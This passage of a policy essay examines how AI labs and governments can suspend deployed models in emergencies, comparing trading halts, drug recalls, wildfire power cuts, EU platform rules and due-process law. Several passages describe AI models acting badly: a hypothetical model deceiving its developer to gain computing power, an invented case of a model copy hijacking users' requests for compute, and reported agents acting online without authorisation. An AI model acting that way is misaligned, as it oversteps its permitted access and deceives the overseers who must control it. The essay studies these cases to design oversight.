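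The Commerce Department usually controls a product by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter. It can move faster by sending one company a letter saying that it now needs a licence for specified exports, as it did with the chipmaker Nvidia in 2022 and again in 2025. The June letter, which required Anthropic to get approval before giving any foreigner access, resembles such an order. This route suits an emergency because the government doesn't have to consult the public or publish its evidence.

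The order is open to several legal objections:

- Using a hosted model may not be an export, because the weights stay on the server. In advisory opinions since 2009, Commerce has treated remote use of a provider's computers as a service, not an export of the software that runs on them.
- The rule on foreigners inside the United States covers the release of technology or source code to them. A user who chats with Fable 5 normally sees neither, although a particular answer might contain controlled technology.
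- Commerce's power to write to individual companies is tied to particular dangers, such as weapons programmes and military users. An order covering every foreigner, including Canadian engineers on Anthropic's own staff, is hard to fit into those categories.
- Courts have treated software code as a form of speech, so a ban on supplying a model's answers could raise a free-speech claim under the First Amendment.

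In September 2024 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would have extended export controls to remote access, but it did not become law in that Congress. The bill would have had little purpose if the existing statute clearly covered remote access, which gives the first objection some support. The government could answer that a model able to write attack code transfers technology each time it does so. That argument is stronger for Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, than for the routine repairs described in the Amazon report.

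Anthropic would have had trouble testing these objections in court. The 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from the law that usually lets courts review whether an agency acted reasonably and on the evidence. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or goes beyond what Congress authorised. However, judges tend to defer to the government on national security, and this order ended after 18 days, before a full case could have been decided.

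The order also created legal risks for Anthropic's customers. Greenberg Traurig points out that a company might itself give foreign staff access to a controlled model through an internal tool that automatically sends requests to it. OpenAI's terms make customers solely responsible for complying with export law when they use the service. A customer that connected a restricted model to its own software could therefore face a compliance problem as well as an outage.

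Export controls are a poor substitute for a legal power to recall AI models. They are designed to keep technology from foreigners, so if Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, Americans misusing the model would have kept their access. A law written for dangerous models could apply to all users and set the standard of evidence for a recall.

Congress does not appear to have passed such a law since. According to ConductAtlas, one federal bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would put the Federal Trade Commission in charge of what developers disclose about their models. Better disclosure could help outsiders judge a shutdown, but it would not give anyone the power to order one.

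### Whether consumers have a remedy

Consumer contracts offer users little protection when a company withdraws a single model. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, promise advance notice and a refund of unused prepayments if the company discontinues its "Services". ChatGPT would still exist after losing one model, so OpenAI could argue that this promise does not apply. The terms also allow changes to the services for safety reasons. They require 30 days' notice of a harmful change to the terms, but not of a change to the product. OpenAI limits its total liability to the greater of $100 or what the customer paid in the last 12 months.

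OpenAI lets users appeal if it suspends their account by mistake. An appeal helps someone wrongly identified by a filter as a criminal, but not someone who loses access because a model is withdrawn from everyone. Anthropic's consumer terms, as ConductAtlas quotes them, allow suspension without notice if the company believes a user has broken the terms or if the law requires it. The quoted grounds do not include a danger in the model itself.

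European consumers have stronger rights. Under the EU's 2019 directive on digital content and services, a company can change a continuing service only for a valid reason given in its contract. If the change makes the service noticeably worse, the company must tell consumers reasonably in advance, and they can cancel free of charge within 30 days and recover what they paid for the remaining period. A suspected catastrophe is surely a valid reason. The directive has no separate emergency exception, but a court could find that an hour's warning, or even none, was reasonable if more would have been dangerous, though consumers would still have the right to cancel.

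In the United States, consumers would mostly have to show that a company misled them. Someone who bought a lifetime subscription because the company promised a permanent companion has a plausible case, but someone who paid monthly for whichever models Anthropic offered does not.

The refunds are small in any case. If a subscriber pays $20 a month and the suspended model provides half of the value, a 19-day suspension would justify a refund of about $6. Businesses can lose far more, but the European directive doesn't protect them, and their contracts exclude most of what they would claim. Consumer law can therefore get some people their money back, but it won't make a lab restore a model or pay for most of the harm a sudden withdrawal causes.

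### Who may act, and under what conditions

| Who may act | Ground | Notice to users | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, under its business terms | Reasonable belief in a risk to its services, or a legal ban on supply | Reasonable efforts, possibly afterwards | 45 days of talks, then arbitration; a court can grant an injunction |
| OpenAI, under its business terms of May 2025 | Legal duty, breach, or dangerous use by the customer | Beforehand where possible | 60 days of talks, then arbitration |
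| OpenAI, under its 2026 consumer terms | Breach, legal duty, or risky use by the user | None promised for a suspension | Appeal to OpenAI |
| Labs that signed the EU code | Systemic risk above the level the lab accepts | None specified | The AI Office can question the lab's assessment |
| European Commission | Restriction, withdrawal or recall is necessary and appropriate | None specified; the provider normally gets ten working days to respond | Prompt review after urgent action; EU courts |
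| California and New York | No power to order a shutdown; fines for breaking planning and reporting rules | None | State courts |
| US Commerce Department | National security, through export controls | None required | Narrow; mainly claims that the order is unconstitutional or unauthorised |
| Developers under SB 1047, which never became law | Conditions in the developer's own safety protocol | None specified | Independent audits; lawsuits by the attorney general |

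## How do other fields limit emergency action without notice?

Stock exchanges, drug companies, electricity companies, online marketplaces and governments sometimes cut people off at short notice from something they rely on. Most did this long before anyone sold access to AI models, so there is a record of how their rules work and where they fail.

### Trading halts

According to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), trading on American stock exchanges stops automatically when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls far enough below its closing level the day before. A fall of 7% or 13% stops trading for at least 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% stops it for the rest of the day. The two lower thresholds apply only between 9:30am and 3:25pm, and each can stop trading only once a day. Because the rules are automatic, nobody has to judge whether a fall is dangerous,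 and lobbying can't influence the decision to stop trading.

Traders get no separate warning of a halt, but they know the thresholds and can watch the index approach them. They can still cancel orders during the halt. When it ends, each stock reopens with an auction that sets a price from the waiting orders. On two of NYSE's exchanges, if that price falls outside set limits, the exchange widens the limits and tries the auction again five minutes later. Investors who wanted to sell during the halt get no compensation.

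The trading halts give buyers and sellers time to take in what has happened. A notice in the Federal Register (2011) calls them a "speed bump" for very rapid declines and says they are not meant to stop prices from settling at a new level. A short suspension of an AI model while the lab tests it has a similar purpose.

Even a precise threshold can be set at the wrong level. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell about 9% and recovered much of the loss within minutes, without reaching the 10% threshold then in force. The SEC, which regulates American stock markets, approved the current thresholds in 2012.

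China's thresholds, introduced in January 2016, were only 5% and 7%. After the first halt, investors apparently rushed to sell before the market reached the second threshold, which would close it for the day. The market closed early twice in one week, and the regulator then dropped the scheme. This supports the worry that people hurry to act when they see a cut-off coming.

Exchanges can base a halt on the S&P 500, which anyone can watch minute by minute, but a lab has no such public number for the chance that a report of danger is right. Exchanges can also correct a bad threshold after a false alarm that stopped trading for 15 minutes, while a lab that sets its threshold too high may learn this only from a catastrophe. A market-wide halt stops every exchange at once, so traders can't go elsewhere, but if one lab suspends its model, misusers may find a similar one still on sale.

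### Medicine recalls

The FDA, which regulates medicines in the United States, defines a recall as when a company removes or corrects a product on the market that breaks the laws the agency enforces. For most medicines, the FDA can ask the company for a recall but can't order one, though it can go to court to have the product seized.

The FDA sorts recalls into three classes, which AFDO's *RRT Manual Chpt 13 Recalls 2025* (2025), a guide from an association of food and drug officials, sets out:

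- Class I: there is a reasonable probability that the product will cause serious harm to health or death.
- Class II: the product may cause temporary or reversible harm, or the probability of serious harm is remote.
- Class III: the product is unlikely to harm anyone's health.

A committee of FDA scientists evaluates the hazard a product poses, under the regulation reproduced in PocketLaw's *Health hazard evaluation and recall classification*. The committee considers whether the product has already injured anyone. It has to support its conclusions with scientific documents as fully as possible or state that they are its members' opinions, so it can act on incomplete evidence without presenting opinion as fact. The rest of the regulation, in FindLaw's *Health hazard evaluation and recall classification*, also requires the committee to assess how serious and how likely the harm is. The company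 can start removing the product before the FDA classifies the recall.

Each recall also has a strategy. The eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, defines this as a plan covering how far down the supply chain the recall goes, whether the public needs a warning, and how to check that the recall has worked. The FDA writes the strategy for a recall it requests, and the company writes it for one it starts itself, according to the text on Chan Robles, a legal website. Whoever writes it must consider, among other factors, the "continued availability of essential products", which includes whether patients can still get a drug they need.

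In July 2018, companies began recalling batches of the blood-pressure drug valsartan that contained a probable carcinogen. The FDA told patients to keep taking the recalled tablets until they had a replacement, because stopping suddenly could be more dangerous. It estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose from those batches every day for four years, there might be one extra case of cancer.

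A recall ends when the FDA agrees that the company has made all reasonable efforts to remove or correct the product. The recall rules don't entitle patients to a refund, but people harmed by the drug can sue the manufacturer.

The valsartan advice made sense because the patients who benefited from the drug also bore its risk. A model that helps someone make a pathogen mostly endangers people who never used it, so a lab can't let its customers decide whether to keep using it. A drug company also has to tell patients about a recall because the tablets are in their homes, while a lab can switch off a hosted model without anyone's help.

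The FDA's classes would also be a poor fit for catastrophic risk because they don't account for how many people a product might kill. A remote chance of serious harm puts a product in Class II, whether it threatens one patient or a million.

### Power cuts to prevent wildfires

California's electricity companies sometimes switch off power lines before strong winds, because the lines can fall onto dry plants and start a fire. Of the five comparisons, these cuts are the closest to a lab's emergency suspension, because a private company protects other people by cutting off customers who have done nothing wrong.

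California's electric companies have had clear authority to cut power to prevent wildfires since a 2012 ruling by the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), according to CPUC's *Public Safety Power Shutoffs (PSPS)*. CPUC's *Staff's Unofficial Compendium of Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Guidelines and Rules* (2022) lists the conditions. A company must reasonably believe that the danger from wind is imminent and significant, use other measures where it can, and treat a power cut as a last resort. It must also weigh the fire risk against the harm the cut will do.

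The regulator refused to set a fixed trigger for power cuts. It rejected a proposed minimum wind speed of 91 miles per hour because a line might be about to fall in a weaker wind, and cutting the power might be the company's only way to prevent a fire. Companies must still publish the wind, humidity and dryness levels they consider, but they aren't bound by them. Emergency services can ask for a delay, and the company decides whether to grant it.

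Companies should give notice in stages whenever possible:

- 48 to 72 hours before the cut, they tell emergency services, water companies and phone networks.
- 24 to 48 hours before, they tell everyone else who may lose power.
- One to four hours before, they warn everyone again.
- They send further messages when the cut starts, just before power returns and once it is back.

The rules allow for cases where advance notice is impossible, but a company that gives customers less than two hours' warning must explain why in its report on the event.

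Much of the protection for vulnerable people has to be ready before the fire season. Companies keep contact details for customers who depend on electrical medical equipment, and help hospitals and other critical facilities assess their need for backup power. They must offer medical customers support that includes free batteries and transport to a centre with electricity. PG&E (2026), one of the state's largest electricity companies, sends these customers separate warnings. CPUC's *Evolution of PSPS Guidelines* adds that companies must hold a realistic practice exercise every year.

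Once the danger that prompted a power cut has passed, the company must inspect the lines and restore service within 24 hours, unless that would be unsafe. Within ten business days it must send the regulator a report on the alternatives it considered, the customers it affected and why the benefit of cutting the power outweighed the danger. It must report even if it warned people and then left the power on, which helps the regulator spot false alarms. PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff Post-Event Report for July 15, 2026* (2026), which covers a power cut on that date, is dated 30 July.

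### The harm these power cuts cause

In *Co-exposure to planned power outages and wildfire PM2.5 and acute healthcare utilization*, Wilner, Jones-Ngo and colleagues (2026) measured how planned power cuts affected emergency visits and unplanned hospital admissions in California from 2013 to 2019. They compared the day of each visit with other days that fell on the same weekday, in the same month and postal area. This method compares each patient only with themselves, which controls for the season and for permanent differences between places.

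On days when a power cut affected more than 593 customers in a postal area, the odds of a respiratory visit were 6% higher, and the odds of a visit for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung condition, were 29% higher. Many people with COPD use machines that concentrate oxygen from the air. The batteries often last three or four hours, but the median power cut lasted 86 hours. The researchers found no increase in visits for heart disease or mental illness, and no increase in visits after smaller cuts.

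The study can't show whether a particular patient was at home or had lost power, and it leaves out deaths outside hospital. It also doesn't estimate how many people the cuts saved from fires. Wilner and colleagues mention two major fires, the Dixie and Eaton fires, that investigators have linked, or suspect were linked, to power lines the companies had left on. The results therefore show that careful rules on notice don't remove the harm from power cuts, but not whether the cuts do more harm than good.

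Power companies also break the rules on notice. In late 2019 some medical customers received no warning. In October 2025 the regulator's president, Reynolds (2025), told Southern California Edison that its failures to notify people were "not a mere customer service issue" because they affected emergency workers. The company's chief executive, Powell (2025), admitted that its power cuts had "not always met expectations". According to LAist (2025), nearly 526,000 Edison customers had safety outages in the first seven months of 2025, compared with 34,000 in all of 2023, partly because Edison had added 130,000 customers to its high-risk areas.

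The regulator has some ways to punish bad decisions. In 2021 it barred the three largest companies from later charging customers for electricity they didn't sell during a cut, until they got better at weighing the harm to the public. In 2024 Edison agreed to penalties of about $2.3 million and PG&E to about $1.8 million over their 2021 power cuts. But by mid-2021 the regulator had never formally reviewed whether a decision to cut the power was reasonable, although it had claimed the authority to do so for nine years. In December 2024 it refused to make Edison explain why it shouldn't be punished for alleged failures to notify customers. Reynolds (2025), in *Decision Denying Petition for Modification of Decision 24-12-005*, proposed rejecting a disability group's request to change that ruling.

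Electricity companies and AI labs have nearly opposite incentives. An electricity company can owe billions of dollars if its lines start a fire, but it may be exempt from liability for a reasonable power cut, so it is tempted to cut the power too often. A lab loses sales when it suspends a model, so it is tempted to act too rarely. Electricity companies can also usually predict the danger from weather forecasts and warn customers without increasing it, whereas warning a lab's customters might make misusers hurry.

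### EU rules for online platforms

The EU's Regulation 2019/1150 protects businesses that sell to consumers through online marketplaces, app stores and similar platforms. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing it because newer laws overlap with much of it. The regulation is still a useful example of a general notice rule with a short list of exceptions.

Under Article 4, a platform that ends its whole service to a business must give at least 30 days' notice and a statement of reasons. If it only restricts or suspends some of the goods or services that the business offers, it can act at once, but must provide the reasons by the time the measure takes effect. The 30-day rule has three exceptions:

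- the law requires the platform to end the service sooner
- the platform has an "imperative reason" under national law
- the platform can show that the business repeatedly broke its terms.

A platform that uses an exception must still give its reasons "without undue delay", unless the law forbids this or the business was a repeat offender. The reasons must cite the specific facts behind the decision, so a vague mention of safety would not be enough.

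The business can contest the decision through a free complaints system, which all but small platforms must have. If this fails, it can try mediation or go to court. A platform that reverses its decision must reinstate the business and restore access to its data without undue delay. The regulation sets no time limit for a suspension and no fixed compensation for a mistaken one.

None of the exceptions clearly covers a danger in the platform's own service. A separate rule in Article 3 comes closer, but it covers only changes to the platform's terms. It lets a platform make those changes without the usual 15 days' notice to deal with an "unforeseen and imminent danger" such as fraud, malware or another cybersecurity risk.

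The regulation also wouldn't protect most of a lab's customers. A hospital that buys access to a model, for example, isn't selling to consumers through a marketplace. Article 4 is designed for a platform that removes one seller for reasons specific to that seller, who can then dispute the facts. A hospital that loses a model because of a jailbreak has no conduct to defend and probably can't judge the evidence. Giving the hospital specific facts could also spread the jailbreak.

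### When a government can act first and hold a hearing later

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking someone's liberty or property without "due process of law", which normally means notice and a chance to be heard first. Courts allow exceptions in emergencies.

In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), city health officials tried to seize 47 barrels of poultry that they considered rotten. The storage company argued that the city had to hold a hearing first, and that there was no emergency because the poultry could stay frozen in the meantime. The Supreme Court ruled that the city could seize and destroy bad food without a prior hearing, and left it to legislators to decide whether a hearing was worth the delay. But the owner could sue afterwards, and the officials would have to pay for the food unless a jury found that it had been unfit to eat.

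*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) was about a man whose disability benefits the government had stopped after written questions and medical reports, but before a hearing in person. To decide how much process the government owes someone before it acts, the Supreme Court weighed three things:

- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to make a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help
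- the government's interest, including the cost of the extra safeguard.

The Court decided that the government could stop Eldridge's payments without giving him a hearing first. It thought written medical evidence was fairly reliable, and he would receive back payments if he won. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Court had required a hearing before the government stopped welfare payments, but it distinguished that case because people on welfare might have nothing else to live on.

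The test doesn't produce a number, but it explains why an emergency can justify a quick decision and still require a careful one soon afterwards. Waiting for a hearing is very risky while the danger may be urgent. Once the government has acted, holding a hearing is much less risky, and each day of delay adds to the loss if the government was wrong.

Later cases show how much the timing of review matters. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after his horse failed a drug test. The Supreme Court accepted the suspension without a prior hearing, but found the procedure unconstitutional because the trainer could have served all 15 days before getting a decision. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Court upheld a law that let inspectors close a dangerous mine immediately. Officials had to answer a request for temporary relief within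 five days, and the closure order expired after 30 days unless they held a public hearing.

These rules bind the government, so they could apply to an order like the one in June 2026 but not to a lab's own decision to suspend a model. They would also give the lab's customers little protection. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that nursing-home residents had no constitutional right to a hearing when the government stopped paying for care at their facility, because this affected them only indirectly. A hospital that lost access to a model because of an order against the lab would probably face the same objection.

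### Features the five systems share

| System | Trigger | Who decides | Notice | Duration | Review | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading halts | Index falls 7%, 13% or 20% | Nobody; the halt is automatic | Thresholds are public | At least 15 minutes, or the rest of the day | None for a single halt | None |
| Medicine recalls | Product breaks the law or threatens health | Usually the company | Public warning if needed | Until the FDA agrees it is complete | FDA scientists assess the hazard | Lawsuits by people harmed |
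| Preventive power cuts | Imminent fire danger from power lines | Electricity company | One to three days if possible | Until the danger passes, then up to 24 hours | Report within ten business days | Penalties and lost revenue |
| EU platform rules | Grounds in the platform's terms or the law | Platform | 30 days to end the whole service; none to suspend individual products | No limit on suspensions | Complaint, mediation or court | Restored access and data |
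| US constitutional law | Urgent public need | Government | None in an emergency | No fixed limit, but a slow hearing can be unlawful | Prompt hearing or lawsuit | Damages or back payments in some cases |

In all five systems, people can find out in advance what kind of event can justify sudden action. Only the stock exchanges use an exact number, because they can measure the event directly. In the others, a person or company applies a standard, such as imminent danger, and is then expected to justify the decision.

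Temporary action generally needs less notice than permanent action. The EU lets platforms suspend a product at once but requires 30 days' notice before they end the whole service, and the Supreme Court accepted a trainer's immediate suspension because a hearing could follow. Chicago's destruction of food is an exception because it was permanent, but the owner could claim damages if the officials were wrong.

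Those who act without advance notice usually still have to explain their decision. California's electricity companies have to justify each power cut within ten business days, EU platforms usually have to give reasons without undue delay, and American officials may have to defend their decision before a judge. Someone other than the decision-maker can also review the decision, except in trading halts, where there is little to dispute. These checks can be weak in practice, as the California regulator's record shows.

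People who depend on a service get extra protection where losing it could put them in serious danger. Drug recalls take account of patients who need the medicine, electricity companies must help customers with medical equipment, and welfare recipients get a hearing before their payments stop. Compensation is less common. Investors, electricity customers and nursing-home residents mostly bear their own losses from a sudden decision, even when it was a mistake.

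## How should the exception be bounded?

A lab that can cut off access to a model without notice can protect the public, but it can also use that power carelessly or for its own benefit. A good rule has to specify who may act, what they must know first and who reviews the decision afterwards. It also has to work in the middle of the night, when the lab may have little more than one alarming report.

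### Who should hold the power?

Under contracts such as Anthropic's commercial terms, labs already have nearly full discretion. The best argument for leaving it with them is speed, since they have the logs, the testers and the ability to cut off access, and nobody can list every danger in advance. O'Brien and colleagues accept part of this argument. They want staff to be able to act even when a danger crosses no preset threshold, and they want contracts to leave the lab "sufficient breathing room" in extraordinary circumstances. But a lab with full discretion is also free to do nothing, and customers can't easily tell whether it acted for safety or for money.

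A narrower exception would let the lab cut off access without notice only under conditions it had published beforehand, and would require it to defend the decision to an outsider afterwards. Helen Toner, head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, favours a similar sharing of control. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), she argues against giving full control to either industry or government, and calls for a technically capable agency, outside audits and legal liability. Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, also wants regulators involved to "keep the companies honest". Neither spells out an emergency rule. Publishing the conditions early helps because the lab sets them before it knows how much money they will cost, but the list may miss the danger that arises.

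Connor Leahy of the advocacy group ControlAI would give the authority to government, despite doubts about its current abilities, because he thinks companies competing in a market should never also enforce its rules. A government can also act for people who never used the model but would be harmed by its misuse. It can stop several labs at once, which matters because, as Adam Gleave of FAR.AI told Axios, "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market". But Gleave was critical of how Washington used its power in June 2026, saying things felt "very ad hoc".

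### Anthropic's proposal for a public authority

Anthropic sells the models but also wants government to be able to block them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for this in an essay on 10 June 2026, two days before the order against Fable 5 (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). When the order came, Anthropic repeated that government should have this power, but under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said the order did not follow those principles.

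In its Advanced AI Framework, published the same month, Anthropic (2026) sets out how such a process could work. Large developers would publish reports on the risks of their models, and independent evaluators would review them. A government agency could then act if:

- a developer had not published the required reports or evaluations
- the evaluator lacked independence, skill, time or access
- the developer's assessment or the evaluator's found that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with its safeguards on.

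The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. To prevent overreach, Anthropic suggests making the agency go to court instead of issuing orders itself. If a catastrophe were imminent, a temporary measure could take effect immediately, but it would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency would have to treat equally capable models alike, and it could not act on its own assessment of the risk. Anthropic offers these safeguards as options that legislators can combine.

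Barring the agency from relying on its own assessment would probably have prevented the June order, since no evaluator is publicly known to have found that Fable 5 posed such a risk. But it would also stop the agency from acting on a real danger it had learned of from classified intelligence. A jailbreak could also spread before any evaluator had looked at it, because developers would publish risk reports only every six months. A workable version would let the agency commission an urgent evaluation and act provisionally while that evaluation is under way.

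Axios predicted that Amodei's essay would revive accusations that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* calls the June order "rushed, opaque, and legally dubious", but suggests it could still help Anthropic get the rules it wants. *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* makes a similar prediction and warns against requiring a government licence before each release. The June framework is milder, since it does not require approval for every release and applies only to developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. By 30 November, however, Amodei was proposing mandatory testing and a regulator that could ban the release of a model it found too dangerous (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026), which is closer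 to what the critics fear.

The two sides are closer on withdrawal. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* also asks Congress for a statute with clear standards and transparent procedures, run by civilians. The two sides disagree mostly about who may release a model, while an emergency rule applies to models that people already use.

The lab should make the first decision in an emergency, because it can act fastest and usually has the most evidence. But it is badly placed to judge whether it was right to suspend access or to refuse to. So an outsider should review each suspension within days, and a public authority should be able to order a suspension if the lab won't act. The lab and the authority should face the same limits.

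### Limits on starting a suspension

A severity threshold would limit the exception to harm on the scale used in California's SB 53, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. It would stop a lab from skipping notice because a model had become embarrassing or expensive to run. But it could delay a justified shutdown if staff first had to estimate a death toll. The rule should therefore require only that the harm could plausibly be that large, which an expert can often judge quickly.

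A minimum standard of evidence guards against cutoffs based on vague or invented fears. If any narrow jailbreak were enough, a lab or government could withdraw almost any model whenever it liked. But a lab that waited for proof might wait until someone had made a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues give a sample threshold for biology that avoids this delay. It is met if a user designs a dangerous new pathogen, or uses the same abilities to design a harmless organism. The lab would then call an emergency meeting, limit the model to safety-critical customers and move everyone else to its previous model.

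The standard of evidence should also rise with the length of the suspension. A specific, credible report is enough to suspend access for a few days, because the lab can use that time to test the report. Keeping the model off for weeks should require a reproduced demonstration or, where reproducing it would be unsafe, the judgment of independent experts.

The lab should also have to show that neither giving notice nor imposing a lesser restriction would be enough. Otherwise, it could use a small danger as an excuse to drop a model it no longer wanted to run. But it shouldn't have to try each milder measure first, because a jailbreak could spread in the meantime. It should only have to write a sentence or two on why each alternative would fall short.

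Narrow scope means suspending only the models, functions and customers that the danger involves. This prevents a lab from retiring several old models after finding a fault in one. But sorting customers takes time, and Anthropic couldn't do it in June because it had no way to check their nationality. Other models may also share the fault. In a hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, a company finds that its model has deceived it to gain computing power, and it won't bring back any earlier model until it knows whether that model would do the same. A lab should therefore be able to start with a wide suspension and narrow it over the next few days.

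### Limits on continuing it

Automatic expiry stops a suspension from becoming an unannounced retirement. It doesn't delay the shutdown, but it could bring back a dangerous model merely because the tests had overrun. O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for restoring a model that is demonstrably capable of causing a catastrophe. The lab should therefore be able to renew a suspension more than once, with current evidence each time. If the tests confirm a danger that can't be fixed, the lab should say so and retire the model.

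Promptly disclosing the reasons for a suspension makes it harder for a lab to hide a commercial or political motive, and helps customers decide whether to wait or switch providers. But disclosure could delay the suspension if lawyers had to approve an explanation first, and a detailed explanation could teach people the jailbreak that prompted it. A lab can announce the suspension as it happens, give a general reason the next day and show the details only to reviewers. O'Brien and colleagues recommend contacting safety-critical customers before ordinary businesses and individual subscribers.

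Outside review guards against a lab that overstates a danger or restores a lucrative model too early. Review would be dangerous only if the lab needed permission before cutting off access. Vaccine trials, which O'Brien and colleagues mention, offer a precedent. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several companies paused their trials when a participant fell ill. An independent safety board investigates and recommends whether to restart, and regulators then accept the recommendation or ask for more information. AstraZeneca needed agreement from regulators in five countries to continue one trial, so this kind of review can also delay a useful product for too long.

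Reviewers could work faster if they already knew the model. Toner suggests assessing each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, instead of relying mainly on checks before release, which companies are under pressure to rush. Amodei's November proposals include independent experts who would work inside the labs with the same access as employees. These experts could begin examining a suspension within hours, though they might find it harder to contradict the staff after months of working alongside them.

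A duty to provide a fallback or compensation would stop the lab from ignoring what users lose, but it could also make the lab more reluctant to act. Refunding a three-day suspension costs at most three days of sales, while paying for every customer's lost profits could cost many times more. Refunds and practical help are less likely than unlimited damages to deter the lab from suspending access. The lab also shouldn't have to wait until every hospital has switched to a fallback, which is a reason to arrange the most important fallbacks in advance.

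O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that labs could pool their losses, as shipowners do through mutual insurance associations. A fund could pay part of a lab's costs when the lab has to pull a model. The fund would need rules to stop labs from taking bigger risks at other members' expense.

Limits that apply before a shutdown can delay it a great deal, while those that apply afterward, such as expiry and review, cause little delay. A sensible rule would therefore make it easy to cut off access on the first night and much harder to keep it cut off a week later.

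### A four-stage response

A lab can meet these limits quickly only if it has prepared. O'Brien and colleagues adapt a process from cybersecurity:

- Preparation: the lab works out how its model could contribute to a catastrophe and sets triggers. It builds tools to restrict or stop the model, gives each person a role and trains them in it. It also agrees fallbacks with customers whose services keep people safe.
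- Monitoring and analysis: the lab keeps testing the model after release and watches its logs, complaints, news reports and findings from outside researchers. Staff sort alerts into real incidents, approved activities such as security tests, and false alarms.
- Execution: the lab alerts the government and other companies, judges how severe the problem is and limits the damage, perhaps by closing an account. It then tries to remove the cause, which may mean changing the model. Safety-critical customers move to their fallbacks.
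- Recovery and follow-up: the lab repairs and retests the model, ideally with outside help, before restoring it. It informs customers, considers refunds and works out why its earlier checks missed the danger.

Suppose a lab finds a jailbreak that gets its model to help with biological weapons. If the lab has prepared, a staff member can look up the trigger for cutting off access, switch most customers to an older model and call the hospitals on a list. If it hasn't, that person first has to find out who is allowed to decide, which customers are hospitals and whether the older model has the same weakness.

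O'Brien and colleagues published this plan in 2023 and call it tentative. Cybersecurity teams have used similar processes for years, but no lab is publicly known to have used this plan to respond to a suspected catastrophic risk in a model it was already selling.

### Who may stop the model inside a lab

O'Brien and colleagues describe several ways to divide authority but don't recommend one. A lab could automate some decisions, because software can cause damage before managers can meet. In 2012 a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. Automation suits narrow actions with clear triggers, such as blocking an answer that explains how to design a pathogen. Automatically cutting off access to a whole model is riskier, since one false alarm could affect millions of people.

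A lab could also let any one of several people cut off access. Any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it, and Amazon lets customer support staff remove products from sale when buyers report them as defective. Sharing the authority this way would prevent one reluctant executive from blocking a shutdown, but each extra person who has it could use it by mistake.

The lab could bind itself to follow its plan. It could build some responses into its software, make public commitments or accept penalties for breaking the plan. Governments could also require a plan and punish labs that ignore it.

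An invented case combines automatic and human decisions. Between 1am and 2am, about 15% of a model's answers are unrelated to what users asked, and this rises to about 30% over the next hour. One copy of the model has been hijacking other users' requests to get more computing power. Once users have marked 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, the system automatically cuts off everyone except a short list of essential customers. By 5am the security team understands what is happening. The chief executive is asleep, so the team leader consults the plan and shuts down the model completely.

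The automatic trigger in this case is rather slow because people see only about a tenth of the bad answers, and software uses the rest. If the 3% limit counts all answers, the trigger would not activate until about 30% of them were bad, even if users marked every bad answer they saw. The team leader's authority to act alone is therefore at least as important as the trigger.

A lab could reasonably let the security leader on duty suspend a model for a day, and require a senior executive's approval to extend the suspension. Nobody responsible for sales should have a veto. The lab would also need its resellers to obey the decision, because a cloud company that holds a copy of the weights could otherwise keep the model running.

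### Writing the power into contracts

O'Brien and colleagues advise labs to state in their contracts that they may shut down or restrict a model, and to explain these actions publicly before an emergency. Listing these actions would close the gap in OpenAI's 2025 business agreement, which tied an emergency suspension to the customer's own use of the service. Labs' contracts should also require customers in critical infrastructure and other high-stakes fields to maintain fallbacks.

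Some contracts promise a minimum uptime or a deadline for fixing faults. Such promises could push a lab to restore a dangerous model early, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend exceptions for extraordinary cases. Before releasing a model, labs should also settle what refunds they would owe for cutting off access, so that nobody has to negotiate them during an emergency.

A contract that requires a fallback doesn't ensure that the fallback works. A company may sign the contract, buy a cheaper system as its backup and never test that system. If lives depend on the service, the lab should ask for evidence of a successful practice run with the backup.

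### Labs that wait too long

A lab that shuts down a model may lose sales to less cautious competitors and damage its reputation for reliability. Customers may also sue if its contracts don't clearly allow the shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues expect labs to become more reluctant to act as more businesses build their products around a model.

Recent pauses in training show that labs sometimes put safety ahead of commercial pressure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that both companies temporarily halted some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, after AI agents in test environments had acted on the internet without authorisation. However, like the delayed releases of 2026, these pauses didn't break any customer's product.

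Hornstein's headline, *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, indicates that even slower development can worry customers. A sudden shutdown would presumably worry them more.

A reluctant lab can decline to suspend a model even when it has permission, so its safety policy or the law could require suspension once the lab has confirmed a catastrophic danger that it can't otherwise contain. This requirement might tempt a lab to avoid confirming dangers, so outside researchers and the lab's own staff need a way to report them to someone other than the lab. Anthropic's framework would protect employees who report in good faith to the government. A public authority could also suspend similar models from several labs at once, so that the most cautious lab wouldn't lose customers to the others.

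### Safety as a pretext

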